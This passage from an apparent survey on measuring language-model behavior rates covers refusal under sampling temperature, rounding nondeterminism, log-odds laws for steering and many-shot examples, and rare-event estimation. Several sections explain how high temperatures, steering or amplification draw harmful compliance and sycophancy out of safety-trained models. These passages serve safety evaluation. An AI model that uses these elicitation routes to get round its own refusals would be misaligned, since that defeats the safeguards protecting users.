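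Raising the temperature changed the first tokens of responses more than it changed how often the model refused. Howard and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-7B on one collection, where 87 of its 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens 43% of the time. About half of those samples no longer matched any known refusal opening, yet 93.4% of the responses on that collection were still refusals. A tracked set based on greedy openings would have greatly overstated the drop in refusals.

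Truncation also affected these results. With Llama's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and nearly all at 2. They switched Llama to p-less sampling, another truncation method, which kept its text coherent.

High temperatures can cause this collapse by raising the combined probability of many unlikely tokens. Suppose one token is 100 million times as probable as each of 100,000 others. At a temperature of 1, the others have a combined probability of 0.1%. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each ratio, so the favored token is only 10,000 times as probable as each of the others, and their combined probability rises to 91%. Top-p at 0.9 would keep most of them. Top-k at 20 would keep just 19, with a combined probability of about 0.2%.

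Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 and got very different results. Larsen found mixed labels across five samples for 23.6% of prompts, while Howard and colleagues found a coherent non-refusal in ten samples for only 3.2% of the prompts that Llama refused under greedy decoding. The studies differed in their prompts, labels, truncation and response length, and Howard and colleagues excluded prompts that Llama answered under greedy decoding. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so a rate reported with only the model's name and temperature would be nearly impossible to compare with another.

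A system can also use different decoding for different prompts. Howard and colleagues propose starting a greedy response to every prompt and keeping it if it is a refusal. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples a new response at the high temperature. Of the prompts the model refused under greedy decoding, this raised the average share it still refused at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%.

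### Tiny numerical differences

At temperature 0, Llama produced five identical texts across Larsen's seeds for only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so the differences between texts probably came from rounding. Part of the variation in the labels came from the judge, which gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 prompts where Qwen's five responses were identical.

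Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. Because of rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half a step and the sum rounds back down both times.

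*LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason that nearly all commercial model services give inconsistent outputs.

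The differences matter under greedy decoding when the top two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The log-odds between them changed by about 0.125, which is a single rounding step for a BF16 logit between 16 and 32. After that point, the two runs predict each token from different preceding text.

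Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, GPU count and batch size. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, more than 90% of problems produced diverging responses in the 16-bit format BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the 12 setups in BF16. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation in accuracy was 9.2 points. That benchmark has only 30 competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The responses were also long, and their length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens between setups.

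Rounding also affects sampled responses. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times in each setup on four types of GPU. The noise in the logits was about the same for probable and improbable tokens, but it mainly changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because under the softmax a logit shift barely changes a probability near 0 or 1.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in batches of 8, 32 and 128. Only the response from the batch of 8 differed from the response run alone, starting at token 58. This test shows that batching can change a response, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often.

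So far, there is little evidence that rounding shifts overall refusal rates. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared safety verdicts under different batch conditions and found no overall effect in a test sensitive to changes of 4.7 points. A few verdicts changed, more often toward unsafe responses, but these changes disappeared with software that performs the additions in the same order regardless of the batch.

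*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) also found that speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them, did not detectably change safety results. In 25 of the paper's 27 main comparisons, the results were equivalent to within 3 points.

Even random changes are a problem when studying a weak intervention. An edit that adds 0.05 to a logit could change many greedy responses, but so could moving the unmodified model to another GPU. The researcher should rerun the original model with a different batch size and count how many verdicts change. If the intervention changes about as many verdicts, in both directions, the test hasn't detected an effect.

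### What a reported rate should state

Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several responses at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean, the average length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. A reader also needs the settings in the table to interpret the rate or repeat the measurement.

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The set, any filtering, the system prompt and the chat template |
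| Sampling | Temperature, top-k, top-p and the order in which the program applies them |
| Penalties | Any reduction in the logits of tokens already used |
| Length | The maximum number of tokens and what happens to unfinished responses |
| Reasoning | Whether the model reasons before answering and which part the judge reads |
| Repetition | Samples per prompt, seeds and how the verdicts are combined |
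| Judge | The model or rule, its instructions, its temperature and the labels |
| Hardware and software | Number format, GPU type and count, batch size and software version |

Penalties are easy to miss because they may be part of a model's default settings. For Qwen3.5-9B, Howard and colleagues used a presence penalty of 1.5, which subtracts 1.5 from the logit of any token that has already appeared in the response. At a temperature of 1, this divides the token's odds by about 4.5, a larger change than many interventions make.

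## Can log-odds laws for in-context examples and steering predict behavior rates?

People who steer a model or add examples to its prompt would like a formula that predicts the behavior rate at untested settings. The best-known formula of this kind predicts the log-odds of a one-token answer well, but converting those log-odds into a behavior rate over free text requires further measurements.

### The belief-dynamics model

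In their comparison of steering with in-context examples, Bigelow and colleagues proposed a single formula for both. The log-odds that a model gives the answer matching a persona are

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fit the other four numbers to each model and dataset:

- b is the log-odds without steering or examples. It is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed.
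- a is the shift in log-odds per unit of steering strength.
- γ sets how much the examples count.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount. If α is 0.5, 100 examples add only ten times as much as one.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Here the hypothesis is that the persona applies, the examples are the evidence, and b is the logarithm of the prior odds.

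Every example in these prompts gives the persona's answer, so an ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each, and the total would grow in proportion to N. Language models gain less from later examples. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that the log-likelihoods of unwanted replies follow power laws in the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the nth example add A/n^α to the total. The sum over N examples is about A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), so γ equals A/(1−α).

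The steering term is based on the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the activation, adding m times that direction shifts the log-odds by a·m for any prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this shift as a change in the model's prior belief. A good fit can't establish that interpretation, because an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α) would have the same form.

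### A worked crossover point

The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the persona's answer reaches 50%. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering is at 6², or 36 examples. A steering strength of 1 lowers it to 4², or 16, and a strength of −1 raises it to 8², or 64.

| Examples | Log-odds, m = 0 | Probability, m = 0 | Probability, m = 1 |
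|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The log-odds change smoothly, but the probability appears to jump because the same shift in log-odds changes it most near 50%. The same steering raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 38 with 16 examples, so testing steering on a prompt without examples could miss an effect that becomes large in a long conversation.

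For a single prompt with two possible answers, changing the temperature does not move the crossover point, but the transition around it is steeper at low temperatures and gentler at high ones.

### How well the formula fits

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, three with antisocial traits such as narcissism and two with nihilistic views. For each persona, there were 1,000 questions about whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a general preference for "Yes" can't be mistaken for the persona. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. The four fitted numbers thus had to describe 725 averages per persona.

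They held out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicted them from the rest.

| Test | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits with a higher starting probability | 0.87 | – |
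| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | – |

The fits are impressive for so few parameters, but the test is easier than it sounds. Most held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fitting data always included the same persona and example counts. The results therefore don't show whether a formula fitted with up to 16 examples would predict behavior with 128. Correlation also ignores scale, since halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. Much of the data also lies on a plateau near 100%, which almost any S-shaped curve would match.

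In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering was linear only up to strengths of about 3 for the antisocial personas and 1.5 for the nihilistic ones. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. In Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The formula also describes averages over prompts, and the log-odds of an average behave differently from the log-odds of a single prompt. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −3 and the other half +3, so the average probability is 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every prompt raises the average to only 55.1%, a shift of 0.20 in log-odds. Fitting *a* to averages would therefore understate the effect on each prompt, and the fitted value would change if the mix of prompts changed.

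All these tests measure behavior as the probability of one answer token. The models never wrote a response, so no judge had to decide whether a text showed narcissism. Because the token is the whole answer to these questions, the formula does give a behavior rate, which is how often a model sampled at a temperature of 1 would answer as the persona would. But the formula hasn't been shown to predict how often the persona appears in an essay or a conversation, and steering effects measured on one answer token often don't carry over to free text.

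### Which token probabilities rise with steering strength

The term a·m covers a choice between two answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what steering does to every token in the vocabulary, using a simplified model that assigns each context its own freely chosen vector and computes the logits as a linear function of that vector. They make three further assumptions:

- Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one.
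- A token has one probability after contexts that share its concept and a lower one after all others.
- Training has been perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.

Let g(z) be the average log probability of token z after the texts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting texts. These are the texts from which the researcher builds the steering vector. Under the assumptions, steering with strength m multiplies each probability by exp(m·g(z)) and then rescales:

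p′(z) = p(z)·exp(m·g(z)) / Σ p(w)·exp(m·g(w))

A token's probability rises with m as long as its g exceeds the average g, weighted by the current probabilities. That average also rises with m, and eventually exceeds the g of every token except those with the highest g. So the tokens with the highest g gain probability steadily, those with the lowest lose it steadily, and the rest rise to a peak and then decline. Tokens from the target concept peak at higher values of m than tokens from other concepts.

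In an invented example, a researcher steers a model toward joy, and the next token can be "the" (g = 0), "happy" (g = 2) or "ecstatic" (g = 3).

| Strength m | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 64.3% | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 100.0% |

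Someone who tracked only "happy" would conclude that strong steering makes the model less joyful.

The theory matches the belief-dynamics model for any two tokens. The log-odds between "Yes" and "No" change by m times the difference between their g values. This is the model's linear term, with a equal to that difference. For a set of tokens, the log-odds are not linear in steering strength if steering shifts the tokens' logits by different amounts. In the example, the log-odds of the two joyful words together rise by 2.0 over the first unit of strength, but by 2.6 per unit between strengths of 4 and 6, as "ecstatic" makes up more of their combined probability.

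Real transformers normalize their activations, so the line can't continue forever. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the steering covers every position, the logits approach fixed values as the strength grows, and these values depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. This may explain the drift toward 50% in the persona tests. A model that gives every question the same mix of "Yes" and "No" will match the persona half the time if "Yes" is the persona's answer to half the questions.

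They checked the theory on 11 language models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. The rise and fall appeared for most of the concept-related tokens they plotted, while a few kept rising. In sampled text, the share of responses that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts for the concept's total probability. This share is closer to a behavior rate, but the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text. One curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad". Stricter instructions to the judge removed much of the early rise. In other cases, steering made punctuation the most probable token and the text degenerated.

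### From log-likelihoods to benchmark scores

Researchers who forecast the abilities of larger models have a similar problem. The log-likelihood of a correct answer improves smoothly as developers spend more computation on training, but benchmark scores are harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the loss of predictability through the steps that turn one quantity into the other on multiple-choice tests:

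1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Score the question 1 if the correct option has the highest share, and 0 otherwise.

For each question, they computed the correlation between the score and training compute across the models in a family. When the score was the log-likelihood, about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, had a correlation above 0.75. After step 3, only about 40% did, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The pattern was similar across five model families and 12 benchmarks.

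Most of the error in the forecast comes from the wrong options. Suppose the correct one of four options has a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 60%. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't remove the problem, because the score depends on whether a wrong option beats the correct one on each question. A forecast therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option. Similarly, a law for the probability of one refusal opener doesn't predict the probabilities of competing openers.

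Later work has made benchmark scores look more predictable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy Q directly to training computation C, with −log Q = A/C^k. When they predicted the accuracy of models trained with more computation than any in the fit, the average error was 1.5 percentage points. Predicting the log-likelihood first and then accuracy from it gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, which they attribute to errors in the first step growing in the second.

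Log-likelihoods can still help predict how often sampled answers are correct. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the probability of a reference solution to predict how often Pythia models solve mathematics problems when sampled at a temperature of 1. This predicted the largest model's solve rate about as well as training computation did. On grade-school problems, the fitted parameters barely changed even when the fit included only models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the target model. It is unclear why this works, since the reference is only one of a vast number of valid solutions. The researchers tested one model family and kept the decoding settings fixed.

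The relation is much weaker between models of nearly equal ability. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, ranked seven weak models on each of two hard benchmarks by the log-likelihood of reference solutions. The rankings scored 0.33 on one benchmark and −0.05 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance.

### A law fitted to whole sampled answers

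The main result of van Adrichem and colleagues is closer to what a law for behavior rates would need. They made benchmarks easier by degrees, for instance by showing a model part of a worked solution, and fitted the accuracy of sampled answers with

accuracy = L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability, C is the logarithm of model size or training computation, and H is the amount of help. L and A are a fitted floor and ceiling, and another parameter keeps the prediction from falling below a minimum. Like the belief-dynamics model, this formula adds two influences and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve.

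In one form of help, the researchers edited the model's logits at every token by adding H times the logits of a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt. Across a family of models and many values of H, the formula matched accuracy on grade-school problems with an average error of 1.7 points. So an additive law can describe a rate over whole generated answers, at least when the researchers fit it to that rate and the behavior is giving a correct answer that can be checked.

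The law also predicted the largest model's unaided accuracy of 25.9% to within 3 points when fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth of that model's computation. A curve fitted only to unaided scores was 13 points too low. The main tests used other forms of help for the other model families, and across all of them the law's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for that kind of curve. The forecasts depended on good data. When most model sizes had only one training run, the average error in the logit-edit forecasts was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

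### What a rate over free text requires

The floor and ceiling have a simple meaning for behavior rates. Let s be the probability of a tracked set of openers, and suppose the belief-dynamics formula predicts it correctly. With v₁ and v₀ again as the average continuation values after tracked and other openers, the rate is

R = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀)·σ(a·m + b + γN^(1−α))

So the behavior rate cannot fall below v₀ or rise above v₁. In the invented example with a crossover at 36 examples, suppose that v₁ is 0.6 and v₀ is 0.05. At 36 examples, the behavior rate is only 32.5%. It reaches 50% when s is 81.8%, which takes about 56 examples. If v₁ were 0.45, the rate would never reach 50%, however many examples the prompt contained.

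Both interventions can also change what follows an opener, so the researcher must sample responses at several values of m and N to check whether v₁ and v₀ stay fixed. The formula for s must come from the full next-token distribution, not only from the odds of "Yes" against "No". The mix of prompts and the decoding settings must match those in use.

A researcher who is already sampling responses may do better to fit the curve directly to judged rates, with a floor and a ceiling as free parameters. Krajewski and colleagues' results favor this, since each extra step can magnify the errors of the previous one. Sampling 200 responses at each of 20 combinations of m and N would take 4,000 in total. The researcher could fit the curve to the weaker settings and test it on the stronger ones, which is a harder test than interpolating between steering strengths.

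Even then, the steering term need not be linear. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), one steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B produced refusals on 25%, 44%, 88% and 93% of 100 prompts at strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The log-odds rose by 0.9, 2.2 and 0.6, whereas a linear term would make these increases equal. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so part of the unevenness may be noise, but a line through the first two log-odds would have predicted 65% at a strength of 6, far below the observed 88%.

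## How can behavior rates be estimated when the behavior is rare?

A few hundred sampled responses are enough to estimate a behavior rate of 30%. If the behavior occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain no case of it. Such rates still matter for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a behavior with a probability of one in a million will occur about once a day in a model that receives a million queries a day.

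### Direct sampling

For a rate p estimated from n responses, the standard error √(p(1−p)/n) shrinks as p gets smaller, but it grows relative to p. When p is small, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of cases. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 cases, which means 10,000 responses for a rate of 1% and a million for a rate of 0.01%. Ten cases in 10,000 responses give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

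A sample with no cases of the behavior still puts an upper limit on its rate. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 1,000 responses contain no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million responses with no cases.

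Comparing two rare rates is harder still. Suppose an intervention doubles a rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 1,000 responses from each model, the expected counts are one case for the original model and two for the changed model, and the changed model has a 39% chance of producing no more cases than the original. The table shows how many responses a researcher needs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level.

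| Original rate | Changed rate | Responses from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

The judge's mistakes also matter more when the behavior is rare. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, about ten out of every eleven flagged responses are mistakes, and sampling more responses doesn't reduce that share.

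Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The at-least-once figures depend on the judge's false positive rate, because a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one false case for 63% of requests.

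### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from another model, the proposal, in which the behavior is common, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. The behavior rate for a prompt is

R = Σ p(y) · B(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · B(y)

so R is the average of B(y) · p(y)/q(y) over responses from the proposal. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the response's weight, and the researcher can compute it exactly by running both models on the finished text. The estimate is correct on average for any number of samples, provided the proposal can produce every response with the behavior that the original can. Both probabilities must also reflect the decoding settings in use.

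Suppose a response shows a behavior exactly when it begins with a certain token. That token has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 50% in the proposal, and the models are otherwise identical. Each response that shows the behavior then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 responses from the proposal, about 250 show the behavior, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, with a relative standard error of 4.5%. Direct sampling from the original model would need five million responses to reach the same relative standard error.

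Real proposals differ from the original model at many tokens, and the weight of a response is the product of the ratios at all of them, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, meaning the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability of each token. Over T tokens, the log weight then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √T. The table assumes that the log weights are normally distributed and that every response from the proposal shows the behavior.

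| Response length | Standard deviation of the log weight | Samples for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 170 |
| 400 tokens | 2 | 5,400 |
| 900 tokens | 3 | 810,000 |

At 900 tokens, the median weight is one ninetieth of the average, because a few responses with very large weights account for most of the total. A small sample will probably miss them, so the estimate will usually be too low even though it is correct on average.

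Angell and colleagues limit this problem in two ways. Their proposal distribution comes from the original model, steered to make the behavior more common. At each token, they mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, giving the original a share α, so no ratio can exceed 1/α. After a set number of tokens, the original model finishes the response alone, so the later ratios are all 1. With α at 0.5 and a switch after 10 tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long the response is. An early switch should work best for behaviors decided in the first few tokens, as refusal often is.

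To choose the steering strength, the share and the switching point, they sampled responses to a tenth of the requests using randomly chosen settings. They reweighted the harmful responses to match the original model, then picked the setting that gave those responses the highest probability and used it for all the requests.

With this method, 500 to 1,000 samples per request gave estimates that generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of containing at least one case. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behavior. Its advantage over direct sampling was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

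The comparison is least reliable for the rarest behaviors, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct samples. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response would usually be excluded. If it happened to produce one in those samples, its reference value would be one in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

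Dorman and colleagues describe another option, importance sampling from a mixture of proposal distributions. This is also called umbrella sampling, and it can help if the behavior takes several forms and no single proposal produces them all.

### Logit Path Extrapolation

Logit Path Extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, avoids weights altogether. It also needs a second model in which the behavior is common, such as a version of the same model that rarely refuses. The method has four steps:

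1. At every token, mix the logits of the two models, z = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_modified, and sample the next token from the result. At α = 1 this is the original model, and at α = 0 the modified one.
2. Generate complete responses at several values of α and judge them to get a behavior rate for each.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, using only values of α where the rate is below 50%.
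4. Extend the line to α = 1 and read off the predicted rate for the original model.

Suppose that 100 responses are sampled at each value of α, and the behavior appears in 32 of them at α = 0.5, 10 at 0.6 and 3 at 0.7. The line through the logarithms of these rates predicts a rate of 0.09% at α = 1. This prediction is sensitive to chance. If the last count had been 5 instead of 3, the predicted rate would have been 0.29%.

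The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts and 100,000 responses to each from the original model at a temperature of 1. The test used only the prompts where the model never complied in 100 responses, and split them into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. AUROC measured how well an estimate could tell the two groups apart. To save samples, the method first drew 10 responses at each step of 0.05 in α to find where the rate reached 50%, then drew up to 100 per step for the fit. It matched the AUROC of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

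This saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their rates, because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. The method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the modified model alone as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

The straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold for other models or behaviors. There is some reason to expect it when a single choice between two tokens determines the behavior, because mixing logits then changes the log-odds of the behavior linearly in α. For small rates, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the rate. Near 50% the two differ, which can bias a line fitted to the logarithm of the rate. Suppose the log-odds are 0, −2 and −4 at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Extending that line to α = 1 gives a rate of 0.0045%, but fitting the logarithm of the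 rate gives 0.013%, nearly three times too high. In this simple case, fitting the log-odds would remove the error.

A more serious error can arise if the two models show the behavior in different ways. Suppose the original model flatters users by agreeing with a mistake once in 100,000 responses and by overpraising their work once in a million. If the modified model overpraises constantly but never agrees with mistakes, the line will give an estimate of about one in a million, when the true rate is eleven times that. Importance sampling with the same modified model would also miss the responses that agree with mistakes.

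### Logit-difference amplification

A similar formula can surface rare behaviors without estimating how often they occur. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference:

z_amplified = z_after + α · (z_after − z_before), with α above 0

Logit Path Extrapolation samples between two models, while amplification goes past the trained model in the direction training moved it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, of which 5% was bad. The trained model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question in 1 of 10,000 responses, and the amplified model did so in 1 of 30. Across different shares of bad advice in the training data, amplification made these harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

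Amplification can also reveal a training run's effects early. In another test, a model that had completed 5% of a training run refused a particular request in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied in 1 of every 25. The fully trained model complied in 1 of every 100.

Because the factor varies so much, an amplified rate gives little information about the ordinary one. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure their prevalence. A researcher who finds a new behavior this way still needs one of the other methods to estimate its rate.

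### Weighted ensemble sampling

Sampling can also be made more efficient without a second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel, pause at intervals, and shift computation toward the partial responses that look most likely to end in the behavior.

Suppose a researcher starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, 98 look ordinary and 2 look promising. The researcher resamples each group to 50 partial responses, dropping some of the ordinary ones and copying the promising ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so an ordinary response now has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and a promising one 0.02/50, or 0.0004. The original model then continues all 100. If 10 of the promising responses and none of the ordinary ones end in the behavior, the estimated rate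 is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the researcher forms the groups, so the grouping affects only the noise. Ideally, each group would contain partial responses with similar continuation values. These values are unknown, so the researchers grouped partial responses by their internal activations early on, and later by a classifier's score for the text so far.

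In the main test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations were toxic. The gains were modest, with the best settings needing about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the classifier's score throughout was worse than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story contain little evidence of how it will end.

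With 14,336 responses per run, even the best estimates had a standard deviation between runs of about 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The binomial formula gives 2.9 in 100,000 for direct sampling. The method of Angell and colleagues was noisier than that, at 3.7 in 100,000. A tiny story model may not suit the method, but the result shows that a saving of 10 to 20 times is not guaranteed.

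Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per run. For two requests with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, their estimates varied between runs at least as much as estimates from direct sampling would have. For a request with a rate of 0.25%, they varied less than half as much as direct-sampling estimates would have. There were only five runs, but the pattern makes sense because direct sampling is already efficient when the behavior is fairly common.

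With this method, a researcher can also judge the same responses again under a new definition of the behavior and keep their weights, because all the text comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the classifier threshold for toxicity, which raised the true rate more than sixfold, their reused samples gave estimates within 15% of the reference. Samples from a proposal built for the narrower definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because that proposal rarely produced the milder cases.

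### PosteriorBench

The ideal proposal for importance sampling would produce only responses with the behavior, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal the behavior's rate, R, so one sample would be enough to find it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how close current methods come to this ideal.

The researchers sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a billion in total, with each response limited to 50 tokens. They used simple text rules to check every response for seven behaviors, such as using an em dash or mentioning goblins. They then chose 21 tasks, each a prompt paired with a behavior, with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in 10. The relative standard error of each rate was at most 5%.

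Xun and colleagues explain that an accurate estimate takes about exp(D)/h samples, where h is the share of the proposal's responses that show the behavior and D is the KL divergence of the proposal's cases from the original model's cases. On one task, D was 3.1 for a copy of the model fine-tuned on real cases and 25.1 for the original model with a system prompt chosen from many candidates. If 25% of each proposal's responses showed the behavior, the fine-tuned copy would need about 90 samples and the prompted model more than 300 billion.

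None of the methods was accurate with little compute. System prompts and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on real cases kept improving and caught up with them after about a million, but it needs many real cases to begin with. Steering was required to produce the behavior in more than 10% of responses, and whether it did depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. It always met the requirement for profanity and never did for mentions of goblins. Mixing a proposal with the original model and switching to the original partway through, as Angell and colleagues do, lowered D for every method the researchers tried it on.

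The estimated rates were also inaccurate. With 960 samples from each proposal, the best method was off by a factor of about four on average. Proposals that needed more than 960 samples according to the formula mostly gave underestimates.

That best result took about four million model runs, most of them used to find real cases for the fine-tuning. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, four million direct samples would contain about 40 cases, giving a relative standard error of 16%. So for a single rate on a single prompt, counting would have been far more accurate than building a proposal. Building a proposal makes more sense if it works for many prompts, or if the researcher also wants new examples of the behavior.

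Estimation was harder for longer responses, as the multiplication of weights suggests. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviors in responses of up to 2,048 tokens, one of which was the model falsely claiming to have a body. Every method did worse on these behaviors than on the main tasks, even though neither behavior was rarer than about one in 5,000.

### Rare single tokens

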